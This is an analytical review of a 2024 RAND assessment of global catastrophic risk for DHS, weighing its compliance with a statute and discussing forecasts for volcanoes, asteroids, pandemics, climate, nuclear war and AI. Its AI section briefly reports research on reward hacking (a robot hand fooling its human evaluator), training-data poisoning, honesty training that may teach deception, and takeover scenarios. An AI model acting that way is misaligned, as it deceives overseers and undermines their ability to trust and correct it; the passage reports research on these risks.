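| 1. Expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years, with separate likelihoods and consequences | No overall estimate | Not met | 3, 10 |
| 2. Analyses of the most concerning threats, with estimates where feasible and credible | Likelihoods and consequences for six threats, with numbers for some | Met | 4–9 |
| 3. A comprehensive list of potential threats | Six threats, with scenarios for each | Not met | 1 |
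| 4. Technical assessments and lay explanations | Technical chapters with overview tables, and a glossary | Met | 4–9, Appendix B |
| 5. Factors that limit the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and ways to overcome them | Gaps in the science and a call for research, but little on limits within DHS | Partly met | 3, 10 |
| 6. A forecast for the next ten years, both qualitative and quantitative | A direction and reasons for each threat, but no figures for the change | Partly met | 10 |
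| 7. Proposals for better federal assessment in future | Broad recommendations on research, monitoring and methods | Met | 10 |
| 8. Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | None | Not met | 10 |
| 9. Other matters the Secretary considers appropriate | Options for reducing each risk | Met | 4–10 |

Some of these ratings are debatable. A strict reader could mark the seventh requirement as partly met, because the recommendations address "the United States and other countries" and do not say which agency should repeat the assessment. There is also a case for excusing the eighth, since the words "as appropriate" let the Secretary decide that no new law is necessary. The ninth sets no minimum content, so almost anything would satisfy it. For the fourth, lay readers also have a 12-page research brief by Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues from the same team.

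The three unmet items were missing from the start. Willis and colleagues list what they did to provide the input FEMA had requested. The list omits the cumulative estimate and the legislative recommendations, and it has scenarios instead of the full list of threats the Act requires. DHS may have meant to supply these parts itself. That would make sense for the recommendations, because departments normally clear legislative proposals with the White House budget office before sending them to Congress, which a contractor can't do for them. It makes less sense for the list of threats, which RAND could have drafted as easily as DHS.

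The missing cumulative estimate is the most serious gap, because the Act puts it first and readers cannot work it out from the six chapters. The assessment omits it on principle, following a decision not to center the study on probabilities.

### Whether a literature review counts as consulting experts

The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to "regularly consult with experts" on the six threats. Willis and colleagues relied on a review of unclassified, nonsensitive literature. They report using no interviews, surveys or expert panels.

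For their systematic review, the researchers searched three large academic databases for peer-reviewed articles in English from January 2013 to September 2023. They also searched an index of preprints, two policy libraries and government websites for other material. Articles had to match search terms for one of the threats, for global catastrophe, and for either risk assessment or catastrophic risk. In the main collection of Web of Science, one of the three databases, 625 articles met these criteria, including 251 on climate change, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. The researchers also used works from outside the search, such as the national climate assessment of November 2023.

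Relying on experts' published work instead of convening a panel has some advantages. Published research has usually passed review and anyone can check it, whereas a panel's answers depend on who is invited. The study team also had some contact with experts, through colleagues who connected them with other scholars of catastrophic risk and through peer reviewers, including Baruch Fischhoff, a prominent researcher on how people perceive risk.

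But consulting people normally means asking them questions. Scientists choose which questions their articles address, and few write about the total risk to civilization over the next thirty years, which is the first thing the Act requires experts to estimate. The researchers doubted that formal methods of collecting expert judgments would work well for very new or poorly understood risks. That is a reasonable objection to asking for precise numbers on AI, but the researchers could still have asked volcanologists which of the 16 papers they trust, or asked anyone which threats are missing from the list.

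The study's restriction to unclassified sources matters most for nuclear war and deliberate pandemics, because much of what the government knows about other countries' weapons and intentions is secret. Officials with clearances could have discussed that material with the Secretary and put it in a classified report. The literature review made the study suitable for public release but left that material out.

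The age of the searches is also a problem, especially for AI. They ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the study came out thirteen months later. The next report is not due until December 2033. Even if it was thorough, a single search on one day in 2023 is hard to describe as regular consultation.

In the same month as RAND's searches, UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) used a broader method, combining a literature review with a survey, with funding from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. DHS could have run a similar survey alongside the RAND study or held its own meetings with experts. If it held such meetings, records of them would be stronger evidence of compliance with the consultation clause than anything in the study, because the clause binds the Secretary, not the contractor.

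## Estimating the likelihood of catastrophe over thirty years

The first item the U.S. Code requires in the Secretary's report is "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years". The 2024 assessment contains no such estimate. It explains why, and much of its explanation is right, but the reasons it gives are better grounds for distrusting an estimate than for omitting one.

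### What the estimate would mean

"Cumulative" could mean risk added up over the years or across the threats. Here it must include the threats, because a later paragraph of the same section contrasts assessing the risk "cumulatively" with assessing it "for particular threats". Congress was therefore asking how likely at least one global catastrophe, from any cause, is within thirty years, and how likely human extinction is over the same period.

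If an expert gives a catastrophe a 5 percent chance of happening in the next thirty years, the figure expresses how strongly the expert expects it on the available evidence. It isn't a measured frequency, because those thirty years will happen only once. Thirty years without a catastrophe would not prove the estimate wrong. Others can, however, check the expert's wider record to see whether events he or she gives a 5 percent chance happen about one time in twenty.

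Congress also wanted separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Analysts often multiply the two to get an expected loss, which can make very different dangers look the same. A 1 percent chance of 80 million deaths and a 0.01 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people both come to 800,000 expected deaths. A government can prepare to feed and shelter survivors of the first disaster, but it can only try to prevent the second.

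### Where the numbers can come from

For natural hazards, the obvious method is to count past events. Willis and colleagues collected estimates of how often supereruptions occur, which are explosive eruptions that leave at least 1,000 cubic kilometers of volcanic deposits. Even with physical evidence, estimates of the average interval range from 14,300 to 714,000 years, a fiftyfold difference that depends largely on how researchers account for eruptions missing from the record. The longer estimates come from deposits in the rock record, which is incomplete because erosion and burial destroy some deposits and others remain undiscovered. As researchers got better at modeling the missing eruptions, their estimates shrank. The shortest estimate comes from layers of sulfur in ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica.

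Modeling estimates a risk from its causes. Astronomers can calculate from an asteroid's orbit whether it is likely to hit the Earth. For nuclear war, the mathematician Martin Hellman used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering technique that breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures and estimates the probability of each. He put the risk at about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. There are few historical cases from which to estimate links such as the chance that a crisis escalates, so a model of this kind still relies heavily on judgment.

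In structured expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for their judgments under fixed rules about definitions and procedure. One version is the Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks separately, as the Act calls for. They did this for a threat with almost no historical record, but they considered harms over the next five years rather than thirty.

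Forecasting tournaments add competition and, usually, money. Participants answer many questions, some of which come due soon enough for the organizers to score them.

### A worked calculation

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in any year. The chance that it doesn't happen in one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it doesn't happen in thirty years is (1 − *p*)^30. The chance that it happens at least once in thirty years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^30, which is close to 30*p* when *p* is small.

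The table applies the formula to figures that Willis and colleagues report. The last row starts from a chance per century. If the chance of nuclear war in a hundred years is 80 percent, the chance of avoiding it is 0.2. Thirty years is 0.3 of a century, so the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 0.2^0.3, or about 62 percent.

| Event | Starting estimate | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
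| Impact of an object about 3 km across | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 per year | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war, Hellman's low figure | 0.3% per year | 9% |
| Nuclear war, Hellman's central figure | 1% per year | 26% |
| Nuclear war, Hellman's high figure | 3% per year | 60% |
| Nuclear war, 80% this century | 80% per 100 years | 38% |

The combined risk is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each threat. With the 80 percent figure for nuclear war, the total for these three hazards is a little over 38 percent. But estimates of nuclear war this century start at "negligible", which would reduce the total to 0.2 percent. The choice of estimate for nuclear war, the least certain of the three hazards, therefore changes the total almost two-hundredfold. Halving or doubling the volcanic estimate would barely change a total that included a substantial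 risk of war.

These estimates are for the events themselves, and not every such event would become a global catastrophe. A nuclear war confined to space or a small area might directly kill few people. Nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is to become a global catastrophe, but if the chance were one in ten, the 38 percent chance of a nuclear war would mean a chance of just under 4 percent of a global catastrophe caused by one.

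The estimates for natural hazards also need adjusting. The supereruption figure is based on nearly the shortest published interval between such eruptions, and the longest would give 0.004 percent. The historical average probably overstates the danger from asteroids, because astronomers have found most of the ones more than about a kilometer across that could hit the Earth, and none of those found poses a risk for at least a century. Much of the remaining risk comes from undiscovered objects and comets.

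Assuming a constant yearly chance is reasonable for volcanoes but much less so for nuclear war, where the danger changes with leaders, arsenals and treaties. The combined figure also assumes that the threats are independent, even though a war could follow a pandemic and AI could make either more likely. An analyst who added up separate estimates might count an AI-assisted pandemic twice, under both AI and pandemics, and leave out any threat that wasn't on the list. Asking experts directly for the total avoids both problems, but makes it harder to see how they reached it.

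### Why the assessment does not center on probabilities

Willis and colleagues expected some readers to look for probabilities and briefly defended their decision. They argue that many of these risks involve deep uncertainty, in which any probability estimate is imprecise at best and people only partly understand the effects of their countermeasures. AI is entirely new as a source of catastrophe. Supervolcanoes have erupted before, but rarely and very long ago. Extreme climate change depends on processes that scientists poorly understand. With so little evidence, the researchers would have had little confidence in any probability for such risks, including one produced by formal elicitation.

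They also objected to comparing such different threats mainly by probability, which they thought would hide more than it revealed. Some of the six threats are natural processes that devastated life in the distant past, others are human activities with decades or centuries of history, and AI is a new technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe. The evidence about an asteroid's orbit has little in common with the evidence about a president's behavior in a crisis.

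Their alternative was the storyline, a causal account of how a disaster would begin, spread and do harm. They asked the same questions about each of the six threats, covering the processes behind it, its consequences, the actions people could take and the quality of the evidence. In the storyline for a supereruption, ash buries nearby farmland while sulfur rises into the stratosphere and forms particles that reflect sunlight. Temperatures fall and harvests fail, possibly across a hemisphere or the whole world. Laying out the chain shows how well scientists understand each step and where people can intervene. Nobody has a credible way to stop the eruption, but governments can watch for warning signs, evacuate people and prepare other sources of food.

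For planning, a storyline is probably more useful than a probability. An official deciding how much food to store needs to know how many harvests might fail, and a figure like "0.2 percent" doesn't help with that. But the same official needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on volcanoes compared with pandemics, or on global catastrophes compared with hurricanes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly uses numerical forecasts of biological catastrophe to analyze whether faster science is worth the new dangers it brings, which requires at least a rough estimate of the danger.

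Readers also tend to make their own comparison when a study doesn't provide one, and they know less about the evidence than the researchers did. Pielke, who thought the assessment well done, made his own table sorting the six threats under the Act's definitions.

Willis and colleagues confusingly call uncertainty "aleatory" when the facts are knowable in principle and "epistemic" when they are not. Risk analysts normally use the words almost the other way round. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much one learns, as with the roll of a fair die, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that research might fill. The distinction matters because the Secretary must tell Congress which of the assessment's limits future research could overcome.

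### Whether the Act allows the omission

Congress anticipated part of the researchers' argument. For individual threats, the U.S. Code requires estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible", so an assessor who thinks no credible probability exists for AI can say so and still comply. The preceding paragraph, on cumulative risk, has no such condition, and courts usually presume that a difference like this is intentional.

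Congress asked for expert estimates, and a record of what experts believe would satisfy that request even if the beliefs were shaky. One could object that a total can be no more credible than its parts, so nobody can estimate the overall risk if nobody can estimate the risk from AI. But Congress also required a separate explanation of whatever limits the Secretary's ability to assess the cumulative risk, which suggests it expected an uncertain estimate accompanied by the reasons for doubting it.

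The objection about losing information is even weaker as a reading of the Act. The researchers were arguing partly against reducing risk to probability multiplied by consequence, but Congress had asked for the two separately. The plural "estimates" also allows several figures from people who disagree. DHS could have published a range, named the groups that produced it, and put the storylines next to it.

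In the chapter on nuclear war, Willis and colleagues did something close to this. They quote a 2023 National Academies study that found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, but they also include a table of estimates from Hellman's model, an older survey, the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimate and a forecasting tournament. For human extinction from nuclear war by 2100, the estimates include 1 percent from the survey, 0.55 percent from the tournament's experts and 0.074 percent from its other forecasters. Readers can see how the estimates differ and where each one came from. A table for the total risk would have looked similar, and the tournament had already produced the figures for it.

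### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending two months before the Act became law. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, organized it for 169 participants. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead.

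Participants first made forecasts on their own. Experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate groups, and later the organizers brought them together. The organizers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say, which gave people a reason to understand views they didn't share. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

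In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. The second column of the table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The third column converts them to thirty-year probabilities, assuming that the risk stays constant from 2022 to 2100.

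| Group and outcome | By 2100 | Equivalent over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, catastrophe | 20% | About 8% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 9% | About 4% |
| Experts, extinction | 6% | About 2% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 1% | About 0.4% |

These figures are close to what the Act requires, which is expert estimates of the risk from all causes, with catastrophe and extinction estimated separately. They probably understate the risk as Congress defined it, because a disaster that killed 300 million people or brought down governments around the world could "set back human civilization" without meeting the tournament's threshold. The conversion to thirty years is also rough. If dangers from AI grow over the century, less of the risk would fall in the first thirty years.

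The organizers also asked about nuclear war by earlier dates, so the forecasters' answers can be used to check the assumption of constant risk. In Willis and colleagues' table, the experts gave a nuclear catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030, 3.4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100, which is close to a steady rate. The superforecasters gave 0.5, 0.83 and 4 percent. Taken literally, their figures imply that the yearly risk drops by about three quarters after 2030 and then roughly quadruples after 2050. This pattern could result from using medians, or the 0.83 could be a misprint. The same table lists Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01 percent, but his book gives 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. DHS should check both figures against the original sources before it reuses the table.

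The institute published the results in July 2023, two months before RAND's literature searches and five months before the report to Congress was due. DHS could therefore have had an expert estimate of the total risk in time for the report without commissioning new work.

### Objections to the forecasts

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants' views converged minimally after months of debate and millions of words exchanged, with the largest disagreement over AI. These well-informed people read each other's best arguments and mostly kept their views, so it is fair to wonder whether their forecasts were based on evidence in the first place.

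The organizers share some of that worry. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In their study, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Some participants gave more mundane explanations when they discussed the results online. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then, and another thought comment threads were a poor way to settle such complicated questions.

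The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing human extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter in the same online discussion noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This is a good reason not to present 20 percent as the view of experts in general. DHS could recruit a better sample, since the federal partners employ weapons specialists, volcanologists and epidemiologists who might never join a forecasting tournament on existential risk.

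The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousandth as large would still matter a great deal. Both were guessing, because the survey had tested only the public. DHS could cheaply measure the effect on experts by asking half of a panel for odds and the other half for percentages.

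When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so some of the forecasts could be checked. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the actual price was $7.50.

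The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI more than the experts did, but this doesn't show that they also underestimate its dangers. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Congress therefore has no reason, based on the record so far, to prefer the experts' estimate of 20 percent to the superforecasters' 9 percent, or the reverse, and an honest report would include both.

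The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports combining many people's judgments. But individuals failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a problem for estimating global catastrophes, because a forecaster who always predicts no change will score well until one happens.

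False precision is a separate danger. The institute published confidence intervals around its medians, and one commenter was surprised that the upper limit for extinction was only two to five times the lower. Another explained that the intervals reflect uncertainty about each group's median forecast, not the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. An official who copied such an interval into a report to Congress would make the risk look far better known than it is.

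### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the round reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked them how likely a catastrophe from any source is to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population, and how likely AI is to be the direct cause of one. The first question is very close to the Act's. But DHS would need a broader panel, because AI experts have no special knowledge of volcanoes or nuclear arsenals.

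LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error involving a question framed as a prediction about other people's judgments, and the institute revised its report. The reader could find the error because the questions and answers were public. If DHS ran a panel and put the results in a classified report, similar mistakes could easily survive.

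Repeating the questions is also practical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel revisited in 2026 a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. A yearly panel would meet the Act's requirement of regular consultation and reveal any change in expert opinion well before the next report is due in 2033.

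## What the 2024 assessment found about the six threats

Willis and colleagues concluded that the risk of global catastrophe has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. They expect the danger from supervolcanoes to stay the same and the danger from asteroids to fall. They think the other four threats are growing, although they could not tell by how much for AI.

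| Threat | Likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | No change | Good on regional effects, weaker on global ones |
| Asteroids and comets | One object about 3 km across in 10 million years | Falling for asteroids, steady for comets | Geological record and direct observation |
| Pandemics | One like COVID-19 possibly every 25 to 50 years | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for accidents and attacks |
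| Severe climate change | About 1% or less for warming above 4°C this century | Rising | Strong on temperatures to 2050, weak on knock-on effects |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% this century | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount | Very little |

### Supervolcanoes

Within about 100 km of a supereruption, pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and rock moving at hundreds of kilometers an hour) would kill nearly everyone and destroy every building. Ash travels much farther. When Toba in Indonesia erupted about 74,000 years ago, ash fell on as much as 4 percent of the Earth's surface. A supereruption in the central United States could ruin perhaps 95 percent of the country's corn and soybean farming, possibly for several seasons. The country grows roughly 30 percent of the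 world's supply of each crop.

Hunger would probably kill far more people than the eruption itself, because sulfur particles high in the atmosphere would block some sunlight for several years. The average temperature might drop by only 1 to 2°C, but some regions could warm or cool by 4°C, and the Asian and African monsoons could bring less rain for a summer or two. Willis and colleagues estimate that the local effects would kill between tens of thousands and tens of millions of people, and the global effects between hundreds of millions and billions. They have low confidence in the global estimate. Most of the published numbers are speculation, such as a scientist's remark to a news site, or rules of thumb based on crop damage.

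The effects of a supereruption would depend heavily on which volcano erupted. It would send an estimated 1 billion to 10 billion metric tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. Particles from an eruption near the equator would spread around the world, while those from one nearer the poles might stay in a single hemisphere.

Evacuation is the only proven way to save lives in an eruption. Before Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, 85,000 people left the area, which saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives. Rising ground, earthquakes and changes in gas emissions can give weeks or years of notice, but they are sometimes false alarms, and some eruptions happen without any of these signs. Evacuation also wouldn't help people on other continents who would starve. They would need stored food or other food sources, which the assessment covers only briefly.

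The researchers pointed to the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, which helps developing countries reduce volcanic risk, and its two funders, the US Geological Survey and USAID, as ways to improve monitoring. USAID has nearly ceased to exist, so part of the program's funding now presumably depends on the State Department.

### Asteroids and comets

The harm from an impact depends mainly on the object's size. In 2013 a rock about 18 m across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. An object about 30 m across can devastate a city and arrives roughly once a century. A 300 m object can devastate a country and arrives about once in 100,000 years. If the object were larger than about 1 km, debris and smoke from fires would change the global climate for years. A 10 km object, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would cause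 human extinction unless people had prepared well in advance.

The risk from asteroids is falling because astronomers keep finding them, which gives people time to act. Comets make up less than 1 percent of the risk, but they tend to be larger and faster, and astronomers may notice one only months or a few years before it hits. Many asteroids smaller than 1 km remain undiscovered, although Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids larger than 140 m by 2020.

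With enough warning, a space agency could push an asteroid off course by crashing a spacecraft into it. NASA tested this in 2022 with its DART mission, and it is the only deflection method tested in space. The push is so small that it must come many years before the expected impact. A nuclear explosion near the surface would push harder and could also break up the asteroid, but testing or using one raises legal and diplomatic problems. With less than a few years' warning, there may be no time to build and launch anything.

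Emergency managers would then have to move people, and they might know where the object would land only days or weeks ahead. FEMA and NASA practiced for this in four asteroid exercises between 2013 and 2022. A strike on one city would be a catastrophic incident under the Act but not a global catastrophe, so this work is useful for the annex even though the largest impacts are very rare.

### Pandemics

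A disease can cause a pandemic only if each infected person passes it to more than one other person on average. Willis and colleagues consider respiratory viruses the most likely cause, particularly those with single-stranded RNA, which mutate quickly and spread easily. They distinguish between natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics.

Natural outbreaks usually begin when a virus passes from animals to people. This happens more often as people clear forests, keep more livestock and travel more. The number of new infectious diseases appearing each year more than quadrupled between 1940 and 2004. The researchers think natural pandemics could become two to four times as frequent by 2100.

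The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment describes laboratory accidents as a smaller danger, because laboratories have safety rules and most dangerous work happens in a limited number of places. But the number of laboratories able to handle dangerous pathogens has grown since the late 1990s. One review found 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to highly infectious agents between 1975 and 2016.

An attacker would have to obtain a pathogen, process it, turn it into a weapon, plan an attack and release it. Biotechnology is making several of these steps easier. Designing a virus that is both deadly and able to keep spreading remains hard, because the virus changes as it passes between people. In one experiment, scientists altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through droplets, but it did not kill them. The researchers expect most such obstacles to be overcome within about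 thirty years.

The assessment therefore ranks natural pandemics as the greatest risk for the next decade, with deliberate ones catching up later. The outside estimates it cites for extinction rank them very differently. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. The rankings are compatible because an attack can be less likely than a natural outbreak but much more dangerous if it succeeds. A government that prepared only for the most likely pandemic would prepare for something like COVID-19 rather than for a more dangerous attack.

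The researchers also rely heavily on precedent. They imagine a pandemic that infects a quarter of humanity and kills 10 percent of those infected, or 200 million people, and observe that this would not threaten human existence. Past pandemics are a reasonable guide to natural ones but a poor guide to a pathogen designed to be worse.

The 2024 assessment also uses an incorrect example to show that similar viruses can behave very differently. It states that the viruses behind SARS, MERS and COVID-19 are about 96 percent alike and that MERS does not spread between people. But MERS has spread from person to person in hospitals, and its virus shares only about half its genetic sequence with the one that causes COVID-19. The error does not affect the general point that scientists cannot yet reliably predict a virus's behavior from its genes.

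The main ways to reduce pandemic risk are to limit contact with wild animals, make laboratories safer, guard against the misuse of biotechnology, and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The assessment also lists public confidence in the institutions that manage a pandemic, because health advice works only if people follow it.

### Severe climate change

Climate change would become a global catastrophe through many separate harms that add up or trigger one another, rather than through a single event such as an eruption or an impact. Under the policies and pledges in place when Willis and colleagues wrote, there was a 73 percent chance of 2 to 3°C of warming this century, a 19 percent chance of 3 to 4°C, and about a 1 percent chance of more than 4°C.

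The researchers describe four ways in which climate change could turn out much worse than expected. Countries could burn far more fossil fuel, the climate could be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists think, or ice sheets and forests could collapse at lower temperatures. Several disasters could also compound one another, as when drought ruins harvests in several major farming regions at once. These combinations are poorly understood. Published estimates of the yearly probability of such a harvest failure, which cover different regions and crops, range from 0.25 to 50 percent.

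Most economic studies project that climate change will reduce world output by 1 to 2 percent by 2100, but some recent ones project 10 to 20 percent and a few more than 50 percent. The researchers warn that a loss of about $40 trillion a year could leave people poorer on average than they are today, but their own figures don't support this. They expect world output to grow from $117 trillion in 2023 to about $415 trillion in 2100 without climate damage. Even if climate change halved the 2100 figure, 10 billion people would have about $21,000 each, compared with less than $15,000 now. People in the poorest countries could still become poorer, since the projected losses there are much larger.

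The effects of climate change will worsen over the next ten years whatever countries do about emissions, because the climate responds slowly. A global catastrophe within that time is unlikely, but warming by the middle of the century could make later disasters unavoidable, such as the loss of major ice sheets. The Act's thirty-year window is a poor fit for this danger because it leaves out catastrophes that become inevitable within thirty years but happen later.

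Countries can cut emissions, remove carbon dioxide from the air, and adapt with measures such as stronger infrastructure and drought-resistant crops. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth remains experimental.

### Pielke's reading of the climate findings

Roger Pielke Jr., who writes about science policy, devoted most of his commentary on the assessment to climate change. He emphasized, correctly, that the researchers do not identify it as an existential risk. They put the probability that the warming projected for 2050 or 2100 would threaten civilization or human survival at "low, but not zero".

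He goes too far when he adds that the risks are local and regional, not global. As evidence, he quotes a sentence from Willis and colleagues saying that any one mechanism might not amount to a global catastrophe. But they soon add that a series of climate disasters around the world could, either through direct damage and deaths or by straining natural systems until a small disturbance pushes them past a tipping point. They end the chapter with four pathways to global catastrophe, all of which they call plausible, though either unlikely or highly uncertain.

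Pielke also relies on the researchers' statement that deaths from climate change would not reach the level of a global health catastrophe even over a century. They set that level at a quarter of the world's population, or about 2 billion people, a threshold they took from another publication after noting that no accepted definition exists. Elsewhere they use 10 million deaths as one measure of catastrophe. They also cite a projection of 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050, a rate that would bring the total past 10 million in about nineteen years. Because Congress set no threshold, the assessment can't settle whether that many deaths over two decades would count as a catastrophe.

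The emphasis on climate change may also mislead readers about the other five threats. The researchers doubt that nuclear war with existing weapons would cause human extinction. They find little precedent for a pandemic causing extinction, and no compelling evidence that AI could take over within thirty years. A very large asteroid or comet is the assessment's clearest extinction threat, and among the least likely to occur.

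Pielke contrasts the study with the US National Climate Assessment, which he considers politically influenced, and praises RAND's distance from political appointees. The RAND researchers evidently had fewer doubts about the National Climate Assessment, since they use it as a source. Pielke's more general warning, that the worst disasters may come from dangers few people pay attention to, does not depend on whether either report was politically independent. It is a good argument for the comprehensive list of threats that Congress ordered, which the study does not include.

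### Nuclear war

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days or weeks through blast, heat and radiation. It would harm countries outside the war mainly through smoke. If burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, it would block sunlight, temperatures and rainfall would drop, and harvests would fail. The famine caused by this "nuclear winter" could kill billions.

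Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Willis and colleagues consider a case in which fifty bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima strike every city of at least 10 million people. On the worst assumptions, almost 165 million metric tons of soot would reach the stratosphere. If only 6 percent of the soot rose that far, as one group of scientists estimated, the total would be less than 10 million tons. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs sent up between 750 million and 2.5 billion tons. The disagreement therefore matters a great deal for how many people would starve, but much less for whether humans would go extinct, because even the worst case involves far less soot than the asteroid produced.

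Nuclear weapons could probably kill everyone only if a government designed and used them for that purpose. The physicist Bernard Feld's fallout figures suggest that about 60,000 weapons, each with one megaton of fission yield, could cover all the land on Earth with lethal radiation. The United States and the Soviet Union could have built that many during the Cold War, but most of the weapons they built were much smaller.

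The summary's table of key findings states that severe ecological damage from nuclear war could result in human extinction. The same entry in the chapter adds that this could happen only if countries design and use the weapons to cause it, a condition that readers of the summary alone could miss.

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war differ enormously, but the researchers are more confident that both its likelihood and its potential destructiveness will grow. They expect this because China is building more nuclear weapons, Russia may depend more on its own after the invasion of Ukraine, and North Korea is developing better missiles. They also warned that nothing might replace New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, whose extension ran only to 4 February 2026, fifteen months after the study came out.

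Strategists have argued since 1945 about how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Arms control can make war less likely and, by reducing the number of weapons, less destructive. Governments can also try to limit the damage with missile defenses, shelters, evacuation, and stocks of food and medicine. Some strategists object that a country with good shelters looks less afraid of war, which might weaken deterrence. Others reply that deterrence can fail by accident, and people would then need the shelters. The assessment doesn't take a side, but it describes the measures for limiting damage, which are the ones that most involve FEMA, as costly and of uncertain value.

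### Artificial intelligence

Because AI cannot burn a city or make anyone ill by itself, Willis and colleagues treat it mainly as a technology that makes other dangers more likely or more severe. People who want to cause a catastrophe could use AI to obtain information or find weaknesses. Others could give AI control over important systems without intending harm, and those systems might then behave in ways nobody wanted.

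Much of the chapter explains how such failures happen. Developers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they train a system on a substitute goal that is easier to measure. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a person watching through a camera thought it had succeeded. The trained hand instead hovered between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab. A system can also fail when it meets conditions missing from its training, or when an attacker tampers with the training data. In one study, tampering with 0.1 percent of the data was enough. Retraining doesn't always solve the problem, and early research suggests that training a model to be honest may only make it better at deception.

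The researchers also consider how AI could contribute to other threats. A president might order a retaliatory strike because a faulty AI system falsely signaled an enemy missile attack. A government might also start a war because it trusted AI to locate all of an enemy's missiles. In a 2022 experiment, scientists changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Making any of them would still have required laboratory skill and equipment. As a warning about automated finance, the researchers cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a software error.

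The 2024 assessment found not enough evidence to suggest that AI would turn such dangers into global catastrophes within the next thirty years. It also found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans in that time, and described those scenarios as thought exercises.

The claim about human control is weaker than it sounds. The researchers support it with two publications, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether the sudden new abilities of language models are a "mirage". But an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious, and abilities that develop gradually can still become very large. The researchers also call the risk deeply uncertain, so a lack of evidence for a takeover gives little assurance against one. They also report a survey in which 80 people, 32 of them with AI expertise, estimated a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. That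 date is well within the thirty years, although many participants studied existential risk and may have been more worried than most people.

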